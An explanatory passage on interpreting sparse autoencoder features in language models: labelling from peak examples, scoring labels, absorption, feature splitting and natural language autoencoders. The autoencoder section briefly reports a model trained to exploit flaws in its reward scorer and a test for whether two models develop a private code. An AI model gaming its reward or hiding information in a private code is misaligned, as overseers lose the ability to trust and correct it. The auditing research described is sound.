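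In their study of assistant and character roles, Danilov and colleagues counted 18 features at that newline at layer 9 of Gemma 3 4B, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22, after filtering. Much of the increase came from features for tone and for subject matter, such as animals, teaching or heavy machinery. To exclude features that just followed the wording of the instructions, the team rephrased the instructions, for example by changing "You are" to "You're", and kept only features that remained active often enough. Steering the features affected the replies, but the team steered at every token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the newline's contribution.

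Many features active at punctuation simply respond to the punctuation itself. Bhalla and colleagues cite one from an open Gemma 2 dictionary whose label is about sentence endings or periods. In the example sentence, such a feature and a topic feature could have the same activation at the full stop. Changing the words before the full stop can distinguish them, as in "The dentist bought new chairs to replace the old ones." The punctuation feature's activation should stay about the same, and a monetary-policy feature's should fall to zero.

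A comma inside a sentence can also help show whether a feature gathers the topic of a single clause. In "After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, the dentist bought new chairs", such a feature for monetary policy should be strong at the comma and weak at the full stop. If it is still strong at the full stop, it may be tracking the whole passage, or the model may still be carrying the earlier topic. Researchers who delete punctuation before drawing or pooling a map can't make this comparison.

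## Naming a feature from its peaks

A map shows where a feature fires, but not what it responds to. A person or a language model usually infers that from texts with the feature's peaks marked.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and save every feature's activations.
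2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Mark the active tokens and list their activations after each passage.
4. Ask a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of the pattern.

Labeling a million features costs an estimated $200. Labels from this model scored about as well as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. The 32-token passages may be too short to show the pattern of a feature that follows a topic over several paragraphs.

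### Four readings of one peak

The invented interest-rate feature peaks at "rates" in the example sentence. That sentence alone could support at least four labels: "interest rates", "prices that change", "plural nouns after *interest*" and "monetary policy". Each of the following sentences should activate the feature under only one of these labels.

| Test sentence | Token to check | Label under which the feature should fire |
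|---|---|---|
| My credit card has a fixed interest rate. | rate | Interest rates |
| The airline raised its ticket prices. | prices | Prices that change |
| The minister met several interest groups. | groups | Plural nouns after "interest" |
| The central bank bought government bonds. | bonds | Monetary policy |

Because of the prefix rule, the words that decide each case have to come before the token in the middle column.

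The results may not single out one label. If the feature fires at both "rate" and "bonds", it probably needs a broader label, such as "finance". If it fires in none of the sentences, it may respond only to central banks changing interest rates, or to the word "rates" itself, which a sentence containing "heart rates" would test. Testing each reading with several sentences is safer than using one, because a single sentence may contain another word that activates the feature.

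*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) automates this kind of test. An AI agent proposes a label, checks its predictions against the feature's activations, and revises the label if they don't match.

### One GPT-2 feature, two labels

Neuronpedia has a real case of competing labels. For feature 5824 in a layer 2 dictionary for GPT-2 small, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote "keywords related to economic concepts, particularly inflation and interest rates". Its later gpt-4o-mini wrote "repeated mentions of inflation-related concepts". The two labels lead to different predictions:

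| Text | "Economic concepts" | "Repeated mentions" |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve raised interest rates. | Fires at "interest" and "rates" | Silent |
| Prices rose because inflation returned. | Fires at "inflation" | Silent, if "repeated" is meant literally |
| When inflation fell, few expected inflation to return. | Fires at both mentions | Fires at the second mention |

The top three output tokens that the feature promotes are "inflation", "flation" and "deflation", which favours a label about inflation. "Rates" is also in the top ten, but it could follow "inflation" as easily as "interest". None of these tokens supports the word "repeated". Articles about inflation tend to use the word "inflation" many times, so gpt-4o-mini may have described the excerpts instead of the feature.

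The feature fires on 0.013% of tokens, or about one in 7,700. The dashboard's corpus has about 3.1 million tokens, so it should contain roughly 400 activations. A labelling model usually receives at most a few dozen examples, and the selection can affect the label.

### When the top examples mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the examples with the highest activations, which are the most obvious ones to show, can suggest a false concept. They studied Google's language model BERT, representing each sentence by the final vector of a special token. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia dataset described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and cases. Each dataset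 suggested a clear label unrelated to the others.

To see how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
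| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a unit represents a concept. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one small neighbourhood and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences from another dataset come from a different neighbourhood. Some patterns may have come from the annotators, who averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

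These percentages don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders. The study used whole-sentence vectors, and its units were neurons and random directions. Those have some value for every sentence, whereas a sparse feature is zero on most text. But the choice of corpus can still mislead. Suppose a feature responds to officials changing a limit or a charge. In financial news, nearly all its top examples would be about central banks, and "monetary policy" would seem to fit. Local newspapers would add examples about speed limits and parking fees, which that label doesn't cover.

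A common remedy within a single corpus is to sample examples from the whole range of activations. The invented monetary-policy feature reaches 26 in its corpus but only 6.5 in the example sentence, so a labeller who saw only the top examples would probably miss sentences like that one.

Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on a feature's top examples with labels based on examples from its whole activation range. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. Another model then used each label to judge whether the feature fired in a text. It was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with the broad one.

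A second feature showed the opposite problem. The top examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate. The wider sample produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that was only 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. On average, though, labels from wider samples scored higher, mainly because they were more accurate on weak activations.

Researchers now often combine top examples with examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the labelling model up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes texts on which the feature doesn't fire, then tests the label by having a model predict which part of the range each new text came from.

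### Predicting the activation at each token

A label is useful only if it helps predict where the feature fires. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned this idea into a score. GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron, then used only that label to guess the activation at each token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the guesses $\hat{a}_t$ and the true activations $a_t$, over all tokens of all the texts:

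$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one with no linear relation to the true values scores 0. The method is called simulation scoring.

OpenAI's announcement of the work reports labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2's largest version. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Even the high scores overstated how accurate the labels were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment and found that when a label implied the neuron would fire, it did so only 64% of the time (a precision of 0.64).

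A correlation also may not show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad because it covers every activation but also many cases where the feature is inactive. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is right whenever it applies, but it is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't". Simulation scoring tends to give the broad label the higher score.

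### Right sentences, wrong tokens

Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less compute and ask for yes-or-no judgements. In detection, a scoring model reads the label and a text, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, the model reads a text with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens fit the label. The highlighting correctly marks where the feature fires in only some of the texts.

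The difference matters when a label describes the wrong part of a sentence. Take the invented interest-rate feature and give it the mistaken label "central banks". The test set has four texts:

- "The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation." (fires)
- "The Bank of Japan cut interest rates." (fires)
- "The dentist bought new chairs." (silent)
- "The river flooded two villages." (silent)

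In the example sentence, the true activations are 1.0 at "raised", 2.5 at "interest", 7.0 at "rates" and 0.5 at "to". For fuzzing, suppose the highlighting covers tokens with at least 30% of the text's highest activation, which are "interest" and "rates". For simulation, suppose the model predicts 10 at "Federal" and "Reserve" when given the wrong label, 10 at "interest" and "rates" when given the right one, and 0 at all other tokens in each case.

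| Test | "Central banks" | "Interest rates" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: texts judged correctly | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Fuzzing: accepts the highlighted "interest rates" | No | Yes |
| Simulation: correlation on the example sentence | −0.26 | 0.87 |

Detection can't separate the two labels here because every text about a central bank also mentions interest rates. A fifth text, "The central bank hired an economist", would reveal the mistake. Randomly chosen texts where the feature doesn't fire rarely include one like this. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of tokens, so a random text usually has nothing to do with the label.

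Real labels fail in similar ways. One of Paulo and colleagues' labels described words that connect clauses or indicate movement. It scored 0.74 on a test that compares the label's meaning with that of whole texts, but only 0.04 on simulation. In a passage containing "three months to close down", the simulating model missed the activation in "to close down" and instead predicted activation on "waited" and a later "to".

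A label can also score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One label, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model matched highlighted words such as "is needed" to the label, but the label was too vague to identify the texts in which the feature fired.

Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With Llama 70B, scoring 100,000 features cost an estimated $676 by fuzzing, $588 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation. Running both fuzzing and detection therefore costs much less than simulation, and a difference between their results helps identify what is wrong with a label.

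### High scores without reading the label

A prediction can earn credit in simulation without identifying which tokens in a sentence activate the feature. Suppose the test set contains the example sentence and three ten-token sentences in which the feature is inactive. A prediction that gives all ten tokens of the example sentence the same value, and every other token zero, has a correlation of 0.41 with the interest-rate feature, entirely because it picks the right sentence.

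Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in OpenAI's data. The files list each neuron's top texts first, so a rule can ignore the label and predict activity throughout the first five texts. On 400 neurons, this rule scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which favours it somewhat.

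Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests have a similar flaw. They use 17-token excerpts centred on the peak, so a rule can answer "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted. Chen calculated that this rule would be 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels. Both figures give equal weight to texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't. Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlighting, so Chen reconstructed it from the program's code. When Chen instead placed the highlights at random in texts where the feature doesn't fire, the rule scored 88.0%.

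The scoring models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested simulation on excerpts cut at random places, where the peak could be anywhere. One scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The labels therefore carried information, but a score can count as evidence for a label only with a comparison like this.

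Harder test texts also help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes texts on which the labeled feature is silent but a similar feature fires, and has two language models test each other's labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes a check for whether a label also fits unrelated features. For example, the label "monetary policy" might pass every test for one feature and still fit twenty others in the same dictionary.

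### Why good features get bad labels

A low score may mean that the label is badly worded or that the feature has no single meaning. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these apart with four measures:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes new texts to fit the label. Do they activate the feature more than ordinary texts do?
- **Responsiveness:** among real texts, do those that express the concept activate the feature more than those that don't?
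- **Purity:** do the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept?
- **Faithfulness:** does changing the feature's activation make the model write more about the concept?

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, where *P* is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation:

$$G = \lvert 2P - 1 \rvert$$

A clarity of 0.57 thus corresponds to the feature being more active on the new text in about 79% of pairs.

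One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written to fit that label could be about trousers, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real texts that activated the feature contained the word "belt". The feature was fine, but the label needed more detail. Another feature responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, so clarity and purity were low.

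Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random features per dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using existing labels from Neuronpedia and new ones of their own. The table shows the averages.

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | About 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | About 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
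| New | About 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | About 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Labels for the larger dictionary scored worse on every measure. The researchers suggest that its features are harder to put into words because they divide concepts more finely. Changing the labelling model from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61. Showing the labelling model 50 examples instead of 5 raised it only from 0.56 to 0.60.

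Among labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that already had simulation scores, the top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. A neuron with several meanings can therefore get a high simulation score if its label describes one of them well.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to decide which labels need a human check. Three language models label each feature independently, and three tests score every label. If the labels or scores conflict, a researcher looks at the examples and decides what went wrong. The label may have missed a shared piece of spelling ("missed syntax") or a shared topic or tone ("missed context"). The dictionary may also be at fault, either because the feature fires on unrelated texts or because two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

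The GPT-2 feature would be a good candidate for this kind of check. If all its peaks fell on tokens containing "flation", the label about economic concepts would have missed a syntactic pattern. Agreement between the two labels would be less informative than disagreement, because both came from OpenAI models given the same kind of prompt and could easily share a mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that agreement may reflect shared biases.

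Some newer methods check directly whether a label fits the location of the peak. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model filter labels using texts with the peak marked, and instructs the model not to reward a label that describes only the sentence's topic. The label "central banks" should fail that check for a feature that peaks at "rates".

### Describing the whole vector instead

All these methods give one feature one label, which stays the same in every text. A natural language autoencoder instead writes a new description of the model's entire vector at one position. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models. The verbalizer *V* turns a vector *h* into text, and the reconstructor *R* tries to recover the vector from that text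 alone. Training reduces the error:

$$L = \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This resembles the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder, but a few paragraphs of text take the place of the list of active features. Training has two stages:

1. Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the chosen layer. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, including what a model would need to track to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the vector at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
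2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor comes closer to the original vector. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

The first stage explained about 30–40% of the variance in the vectors, and the second raised this to 60–80%.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

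The main advantage is that a researcher doesn't need to choose a feature first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it switched to Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the user's message. The team counted such mentions token by token across five conversations, producing something close to an activation map for each language. They later found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

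In another test, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system scoring its answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents using the feature descriptions could connect these habits to the model's underlying goal without access to its training data.

But the descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but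 the difference was too noisy to use as a test of individual claims.

False claims about the text are easy to catch by checking the text, but claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check. The verbalizer is also a large language model, so it could infer things the vector doesn't contain. An ordinary encoder computes only a dot product, so it is much less able to add information of its own. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a broader objection in its title, that identifying what a vector contains doesn't amount to explaining it.

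The method also takes much more computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per position, so describing the example sentence would take about 5,000 tokens, compared with ten dot products for a feature's map. Suppose the description at "rates" included the claims that the sentence came from a 2022 news report and that the model was predicting a reason for the increase. A reader could dismiss the first claim because the sentence contains no date. The second is plausible, since "to fight inflation" comes next, but the verbalizer could have inferred it from the subject alone. To test it, a researcher would need separate evidence from inside the model, such as a feature for upcoming reasons that also fires at "rates".

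## When a feature fires wrongly or stays silent

A label such as "monetary policy" predicts where a feature will fire, and the prediction can fail in two ways. In a false firing, the feature is active where the concept is absent. In a missed firing, it is blank where the concept is present. Counting these errors requires texts that someone has already sorted by concept, like these eight invented sentences:

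| Sentence | About monetary policy? | Highest activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. | Yes | 6.5 | Correct |
| The Bank of Japan kept rates near zero. | Yes | 5.5 | Correct |
| The ECB will buy fewer bonds next year. | Yes | 3.2 | Correct |
| Rates went up by half a point to cool the economy. | Yes | 0 | Missed firing |
| The Federal Reserve building was repainted. | No | 3.0 | False firing |
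| The hotel raised its rates. | No | 0 | Correct |
| The river bank flooded. | No | 0 | Correct |
| The dentist bought new chairs. | No | 0 | Correct |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant sentences on which the feature fires. Both are 3/4 here. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, combine the two in the F1 score:

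$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The feature's F1 is therefore 0.75. Counting only activations above 4 removes the false firing but also loses the ECB sentence, so precision rises to 1, recall falls to 0.5 and F1 falls to 0.67.

Because of the prefix rule, the feature has to fire at "Reserve" in the sentence about the repainted building, just as it does in the example sentence. This is an error only if we judge the activation against the whole sentence, since at "Reserve" it was still reasonable to expect monetary policy. Firing on "repainted" would be a clearer error.

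A feature with high precision and low recall, or the reverse, probably has a label of the wrong breadth. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that such a feature follows a broader or narrower category than its label, or a neighbouring one. For example, a feature that fires only on the Federal Reserve would have perfect precision as a detector of central banks, but low recall.

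Precision also depends on how common the concept is. The invented feature fires on one in four irrelevant sentences. If it did the same in a corpus of 10,000 sentences, 100 of them about monetary policy, it would fire correctly on 75 and falsely on 2,475, a precision of 3%. Random text would trigger fewer false firings than these sentences, since little of it mentions banks or rates. To make scores comparable, Jørgensen and Hansen compute F1 as if every concept were equally common.

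The labels used to judge a feature can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen use the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, as labels. A user might mention Europe in a post but tag it only with "PhD" and "applications". A Europe feature that fires on this post would be counted as wrong, even though the post mentions Europe.

### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

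*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a January 2026 study by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, documents both kinds of error in Llama 3.1 8B. The team used Llama Scope, an open set of dictionaries with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

The main test feature, from layer 18, is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which fits fairly well. It fired on coffee words in an English passage and in German and Japanese translations, but missed some terms, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". The team also wrote 16 sentences in four grades of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Both the highest and the average activation rose with each grade.

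Other features with coffee in their labels responded to context very differently. The layer 18 feature fired on "coffee" even among nonsense words. A topic feature from layer 17 fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which is reasonable. A third feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, did not fire on "coffee" by itself but did fire after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison.

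The coffin feature, from layer 29, is labeled "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins". The researchers first say it is also active on coffee and related terms, but their map of a passage about coffee shows no such activation, and they note that "coffee" is its own token. If that map is typical, the feature wrongly fires on coffins and misses coffee, though neither would be an error if the label were "the token *coff*".

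The team found several other mismatches:

| What the label describes | Where the feature fired |
|---|---|
| Morocco and related concepts | Also on parts of "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also on "exposure" in photography |
| Climate change and its impacts | On 96.67% of all tokens |

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee or cafés in their labels. For each feature, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label better than the other four labels, such as "latte art" for café culture. Only two of the five features were more active on their own terms than the other four were. Across all layers, the researchers found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but different maps.

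Steering also had mixed results. Raising the layer 18 coffee feature changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Lowering the coffin feature changed "coffin" to "casket" in a sentence about a funeral, which is consistent with a feature for the token "coffin" but not with the feature's label. Raising a tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed the favourite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, hot tea at 6 and broken sentences at 8.

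One test used the prompt "The biggest event this week is" and a feature from layer 20 labeled as relating to monetary values and financial information. Without steering, the model wrote about a Federal Reserve meeting and an expected rate increase of 25 basis points, to a range of 1.75% to 2%. With the feature lowered by a coefficient of 10, the model still wrote about the meeting and a possible rate increase, but gave no percentages. The feature seems to affect the figures more than the subject.

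Each of these results is a single 70-token continuation, generated with some randomness. Two tables in the study give different unsteered continuations for the favourite-drink prompt, so a change from baseball to soccer could easily be chance. The researchers picked their examples by hand, so the examples show that errors are easy to find but not how common they are.

Ronge and his co-authors conclude that the basic method works, but often not reliably enough for safety-critical uses. They want researchers to focus less on what a feature represents and more on what changing it does to the output and how predictable that effect is. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on evidence from patients without a complete account of how the drugs work.

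### When a more specific feature takes over

False firings show up on an activation map, but a missed firing leaves a blank that looks like any other. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one cause of missed firings to the way sparse autoencoders learn.

"A Is for Absorption" studies a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for it to complete in the same way. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's vectors at the new words, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder weights best matched each probe.

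In one layer 3 dictionary, the best feature for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on a series of S-words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the vector.

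The model was using the S direction in the "short" feature. Its preference for S over other letters fell sharply when the researchers set the feature to zero, but doing so had no significant effect if they first removed the S direction from the feature. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific "short" feature has absorbed part of the general S feature.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the vector at "Reserve" contains a central-bank direction at strength 3 and, at right angles to it, a direction for the Federal Reserve in particular at strength 4. Two features, one for each direction, can reconstruct the vector with a total activation of 7. One feature pointing along the combined direction reconstructs it equally well with an activation of 5, since $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A penalty on the number of active features also falls, from two to one. The autoencoder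 therefore has a lower loss if its central-bank feature is silent on "Reserve" and fires only for other central banks.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. But when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature did not fire whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy. The Federal Reserve example has the same structure, because every mention of the Federal Reserve is a mention of a central bank.

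Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of open ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely silent and one specific feature clearly dominates. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to the end of the prompt. The experiments covered only spelling, so how often absorption affects institutions is still an open question.

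### One concept, several features

A central-bank feature could also be inactive on "Reserve" because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept among several features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A dictionary might have one feature for the Federal Reserve and another for all other central banks. The second might be labeled "central banks", but its map of the example sentence would still be blank.

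In a layer 0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two features for words starting with L, one for capital L and one for lower-case l. They detect such splits by training a probe on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

Suppose 50 of 100 texts about central banks are about the Federal Reserve. If one feature fires on exactly those 50 and another on exactly the other 50, each has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 for the concept of central banks, and together they have an F1 of 1. A researcher who has found both can map the higher of the two activations at each token, so that the map covers all 100 texts.

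Absorption is harder to repair because the gaps in the general feature seem arbitrary, and each central bank that the dictionary represents separately may have its own specific feature.

A blank on "Reserve" is therefore not evidence that the model fails to represent a central bank there. The information may be in a more specific feature, in another of the features that the concept was split into, or in the part of the vector that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. A researcher can check by listing the other features active at "Reserve", or by training a probe for central banks and applying it to the same vector.

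### Features from untrained models

A feature could have perfect precision and recall and still reveal little about what the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

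| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model unchanged |
| Fully randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights |
| Partly randomised | Did the same but kept the learned token vectors |
| Untrained | Used the original weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

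They sampled 100 features from each dictionary, used Llama 3.1 70B to label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a language model judges highlighted tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model.

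A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can easily learn a feature for the word "inflation". That feature would get an accurate label and a high score. The control lacks even this regularity, which helps to explain the result.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the randomised models most remained tied to one or a few tokens. This difference doesn't show in the labels' average scores, because a label for a single word is often easier to apply than one for an abstract concept.

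They recommend routinely comparing dictionaries with ones from randomised models and measuring how abstract the features are. They consider the usual scores useful but insufficient. In the example, a feature that fires only on "inflation" would be weak evidence of learning. One that also fires on "interest rates" and the ECB's bond purchases would be stronger evidence, because nothing in a fully randomised network would give these different words similar vectors.

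### Is there one correct set of features?

Splitting and absorption suggest, more broadly, that the training objective doesn't determine a unique set of features. If the objective penalises total activation, one feature at strength 6 incurs the same penalty as two copies of it at strength 3 each, and both rebuild the same vector. Penalising the number of active features rules out this ambiguity but not all others.

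One dictionary could use a single feature for all central banks. Another could use two features with the same direction, one active only for the Federal Reserve and the other for all other central banks. If the encoders can separate these cases, each mention activates one feature in either dictionary, so the reconstructions and penalties are identical. But the feature labelled "central banks" is active on "Reserve" in the first dictionary and may be inactive there in the second.

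Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states the finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two maps of the example sentence might therefore differ even with the same model, layer and training texts.

One reply is that the features are far from arbitrary, because the autoencoder in Chanin and colleagues' toy model recovered independent features exactly and made errors only where one feature implied another. But concepts in language often imply one another, as the Federal Reserve implies a central bank.

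Makelov and colleagues offer a more practical answer, judging a dictionary by whether it can be used to rebuild, edit and correctly describe the information needed for a task, even if its features aren't the model's true ones. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly treat a sparse autoencoder as a large set of probes with unknown labels. Several different probes can each detect central banks correctly.

These replies support using a feature as a detector, but not the claim that the model itself contains one unit for central banks. A researcher making that claim should at least check whether a similar feature appears in a second dictionary trained from a different random starting point.

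### Directions trained on labelled examples

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can skip the dictionary and learn a direction from labelled examples. One simple method is to average the vectors from examples with the concept and subtract the average over all examples:

$$u = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(x)$$

The dot product of *u* with each token's vector then gives a map. The map has positive and negative values, so the reader needs a threshold to decide where the concept counts as present.

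Makelov and colleagues use directions of this kind as a standard for judging sparse autoencoders. Their test sentences have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". For each name, they averaged the vectors from sentences in which that name was the correct answer and subtracted the overall average. Some newer autoencoders, trained on the same kind of sentence, could change the represented name about as effectively as these directions. The result is encouraging for sparse autoencoders, but the setting was favourable because all the sentences followed templates and the important attributes were known in advance.

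The first-letter experiment was less favourable. None of the Gemma dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues compared matched the supervised probes' average F1. Features in the sparser dictionaries tended to have high precision but low recall, and those in the less sparse ones had the opposite problem. Changing the sparsity therefore mostly traded missed firings against false ones.

Supervised methods have also done better at changing what a model writes. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and prompting, which asks the model to include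 the concept, did best.

In a May 2026 study, Jørgensen and Hansen offer a partial rebuttal, arguing that AxBench used poorly chosen labels for the features. In their own test, they matched features from two layers of Gemma 2 9B to Stack Exchange tags, using the share of a post's tokens on which each feature fired. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all of them.

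With labels from several of the forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still not as well as prompting. The gap between features and prompts mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. The features and labels used in the original result therefore seem to have made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are.

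However, the improvement came from labelled data, which could also have been used to train a supervised direction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model and consider it useful mainly in research, for checking labels.

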